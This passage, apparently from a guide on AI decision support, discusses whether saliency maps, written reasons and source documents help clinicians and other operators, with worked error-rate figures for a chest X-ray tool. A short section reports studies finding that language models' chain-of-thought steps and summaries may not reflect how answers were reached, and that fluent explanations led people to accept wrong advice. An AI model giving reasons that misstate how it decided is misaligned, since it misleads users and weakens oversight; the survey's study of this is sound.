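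| Margin or calibrated confidence | The hospital has checked it separately on weak slices; this is the best default |
| Warning about unfamiliar input | New machines, sites or patient groups are likely, and staff can handle the case without the tool |
| Similar past cases | A large archive has confirmed diagnoses, and readers have time to compare images |
| Counterfactual | Someone needs to know what would change the answer, such as a developer testing the model |
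| Named clinical findings | Operators can see the findings for themselves and correct them |
| Measurements or image patches | Operators can confirm them in seconds, and reading time matters |
| Saliency map | A developer is looking for shortcuts, or a local test found that staff catch more errors with it |

### Whether operators need explanations or verification

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that operators of complex models need verification instead of explanations computed after the fact. By verification, they mean qualified experts testing a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They compare this with medicine, where doctors have prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because trials showed it was effective, even though they don't fully understand how it works.

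An explanation that doesn't match the model completely may mislead users, who can't tell where it is wrong. If it did match completely, it would make the model transparent, and nobody would need a separate explanation. Even a good saliency map may be irrelevant to the decision. On a mammogram, for example, it may highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, when the question is whether to do a biopsy.

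Afroogh and colleagues argue that keeping explanations but having experts check them would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation", because an expert's approval does not make an unfaithful explanation match the model.

The comparison with drug trials is a good argument for measuring performance overall and on each slice. But doctors also monitor how each patient responds to a drug, and a radiologist likewise needs a way to check the system's output for each patient. The dilemma proves less than it seems to, because an incomplete account, like a street map, can still be useful if what it includes is accurate.

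Their evidence from the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is also weaker than it looks. They cite the fall in clinicians' accuracy when biased predictions came with explanations, but accuracy fell slightly further without the explanations. The explanations therefore offered little protection but did no measurable harm.

Guo and colleagues make the closest opposing argument in an earlier paper. They measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions, and they prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. An explanation can therefore help only by making information easier for imperfect people to use.

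Guo and colleagues recommend finding out how much decisions could improve, rather than abandoning explanations. In their biopsy example, an ideal decision-maker with the X-ray and records would do about 25% better than one who ignored them. Researchers can then measure how much of that improvement people miss on their own and how much of it they gain when they see the explanation. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

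*Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, agrees that explanation tools have had limited impact on the people they are meant for, but calls for better foundations instead of a new paradigm.

The two camps differ little in practice for an operator, because both would have the hospital measure results instead of assuming that an explanation helps. Image patches, source documents and measurements are explanations that also give the operator something to check. The experiment with ophthalmologists suggests that this is not enough either, since an operator can confirm that a lesion is real and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

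### Sources and written reasons from language models

Systems built on language models usually offer written reasons, sources or both. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. Participants' overall accuracy improved because the advice was usually correct, but they showed no sign of getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

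Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, but seeing it made people more willing to accept the advice. Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The most accurate group, which saw both the verdicts and the explanations, was right on 66.9% of the cars, while accepting all the advice would have been right on 75%.

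Source documents look more promising. Warren and colleagues let every participant open the two documents behind each verdict, and participants said they had used them in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often participants used right or wrong verdicts. Those given written explanations were less likely to open all the documents (55–57%, compared with 83% of those without). Since everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

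The documents were in the same window as the verdict, whereas in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. A system for content reviewers or dispatchers should therefore show the relevant passage beside the answer.

A model's written reasons may leave out what produced its answer. Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain that these steps can make answers more accurate, but cite studies in which the steps did not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model, and the summary can leave out still more.

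A fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 recommended how to perform brain scans. Its detailed explanations made it seem competent, which led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and users should stop asking models to give reasons for their outputs. That advice may go too far when source documents are available, since some of Warren's participants reported finding errors by comparing the explanation with them. Operators can use written reasons as a list of claims to check, but not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

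### The X-ray case from purpose to single image

Suppose the X-ray tool gives a score of 0.52 to a frontal image of an adult, taken on a portable machine. The hospital's sheet permits this use because the patient is an adult, the image is the right type and a radiologist will read it. The image belongs to a slice with an error rate of 26%. The score's margin is only 0.02, which raises the chance of an error to about 51%, even if the saliency map looks plausible.

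The output has a 51% chance of being wrong, so it is no better than a coin toss. The radiologist should read the image as if the tool had given no answer and ask for a second reading from a colleague who hasn't seen the output. The next table compares this image with others, assuming the margin is equally informative on portable and non-portable images.

| Images | Chance of error before seeing the margin | With a small margin | With a wide margin |
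|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 26% | 51% | 15% |
| All others | 6.4% | 17% | 3% |

Under the earlier rule, a second reader who catches half the errors is worth the time only if the error rate is above 20%. Only portable images with small margins meet that condition. These 243 images contain 125 of the 208 errors, and reading them again would take about 41 hours, compared with 133 hours for all 800.

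The hospital should start from the most specific error rate it has measured well. In an earlier example, the tool was wrong on 83% of flagged portable images and 8% of unflagged ones. If the ratio for a small margin was 3 in both groups, an image with a small margin would have a 94% chance of error if flagged and a 20% chance if unflagged, so the figure of 51% would be badly wrong for both.

Multiplying ratios can also mislead. If the image had both a small margin and the rare warning with a ratio of 5, multiplying by 3 and by 5 would give an 84% chance of an error. But if every image with the warning also had a small margin, the margin would add no information, and the correct figure would be 64%. The hospital should measure the ratios for common combinations directly.

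The three levels sometimes conflict, and the right response depends on which one gives cause for concern:

- **The use is outside the tool's purpose, but the case looks clear.** Ignore the output. A score of 0.97 on a child's X-ray means little if the hospital tested the tool only on adults.
- **The slice is weak, but the case evidence is reassuring.** Lower the estimate only as far as the likelihood ratio allows. A wide margin reduces the chance of an error on a portable image to 15%, which is still about twice the tool's average, and a plausible map does not reduce it at all.
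- **The slice is strong, but the case evidence is worrying.** Check the case. If the same problem keeps appearing, test whether the images form a weak slice that nobody has found.
- **The radiologist disagrees with an output that looks reliable.** Look for a wrong input or evidence the tool did not have, then ask a colleague if the disagreement remains. A low error rate is not a reason to dismiss a visible lesion.

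### What to show first

Software should check the patient's age and the type of image before it runs the tool, so that no output appears for an excluded use. If the use is permitted, the screen should first show one error rate that combines the slice with the case evidence, then what to do. In the example, the message could be: "Portable image, score near the cut-off. About half of results like this are wrong. Read without relying on the tool and get a second reading."

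If the slice and the margin had separate figures, the radiologist would have to combine them. The score, the test figures behind the message and any similar cases can be one click away.

For outputs with a high chance of error, the software could withhold the tool's answer until the radiologist has recorded their own, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces overreliance but requires more effort from people, which is a reason to limit it to the cases with the highest error rates.

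If the hospital keeps the saliency map, it should be off by default and have a caption such as "Grad-CAM map. Colours mark areas that raised the tool's score, not the outline of disease. In our tests, maps looked equally plausible on right and wrong results. Do not use this map to confirm or reject a result." The statement about test results has to come from the hospital's own test. A caption is unlikely to give full protection, since general warnings about AI errors have worked only partly.

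A map with this caption is of little use in diagnosis, so the hospital should have another reason to keep it. One such reason is that staff can report odd highlights, such as one on a printed label, for the developer to test.

### What to log and recheck

The log should include the tool's version and threshold, the score, the slice, every message on the screen and whether the radiologist opened the map. It should also include the radiologist's answer, ideally from both before and after seeing the output, and later the confirmed diagnosis. Without the messages, the hospital couldn't tell whether a radiologist who missed an error had been warned about it.

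Afroogh and colleagues recommend audit trails that record how accurate predictions are in different settings. For AI agents that choose their own tools and steps, they want tamper-resistant logs of the agents' actions, because an explanation written afterwards can't reliably reconstruct those actions.

The hospital should remeasure the slice error rates and likelihood ratios after an update, a threshold change or the arrival of new machines. A new threshold changes every margin, so the old ratios may no longer apply.

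Confirmed diagnoses from daily work can distort these figures, because staff investigate suspicious cases more often. Suppose the hospital confirms the diagnosis for every portable image with a small margin but for only a fifth of those with wide margins. Among the 800 images, it would confirm about 142 errors and 213 correct outputs. The error rate would appear to be 40% instead of 26%. Small margins would occur in 88% of the known errors and 56% of the known correct outputs, so the ratio would appear to be 1.6 instead of 3.

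To avoid this, the hospital can check a random sample of all outputs, or count each confirmed wide-margin case five times. A random sample of 200 portable images would contain about 52 errors. That is enough to notice a large rise in the error rate, but it gives only a rough estimate of the ratio. Combining several months of samples would give a better estimate if the tool and the machines had not changed over that period.
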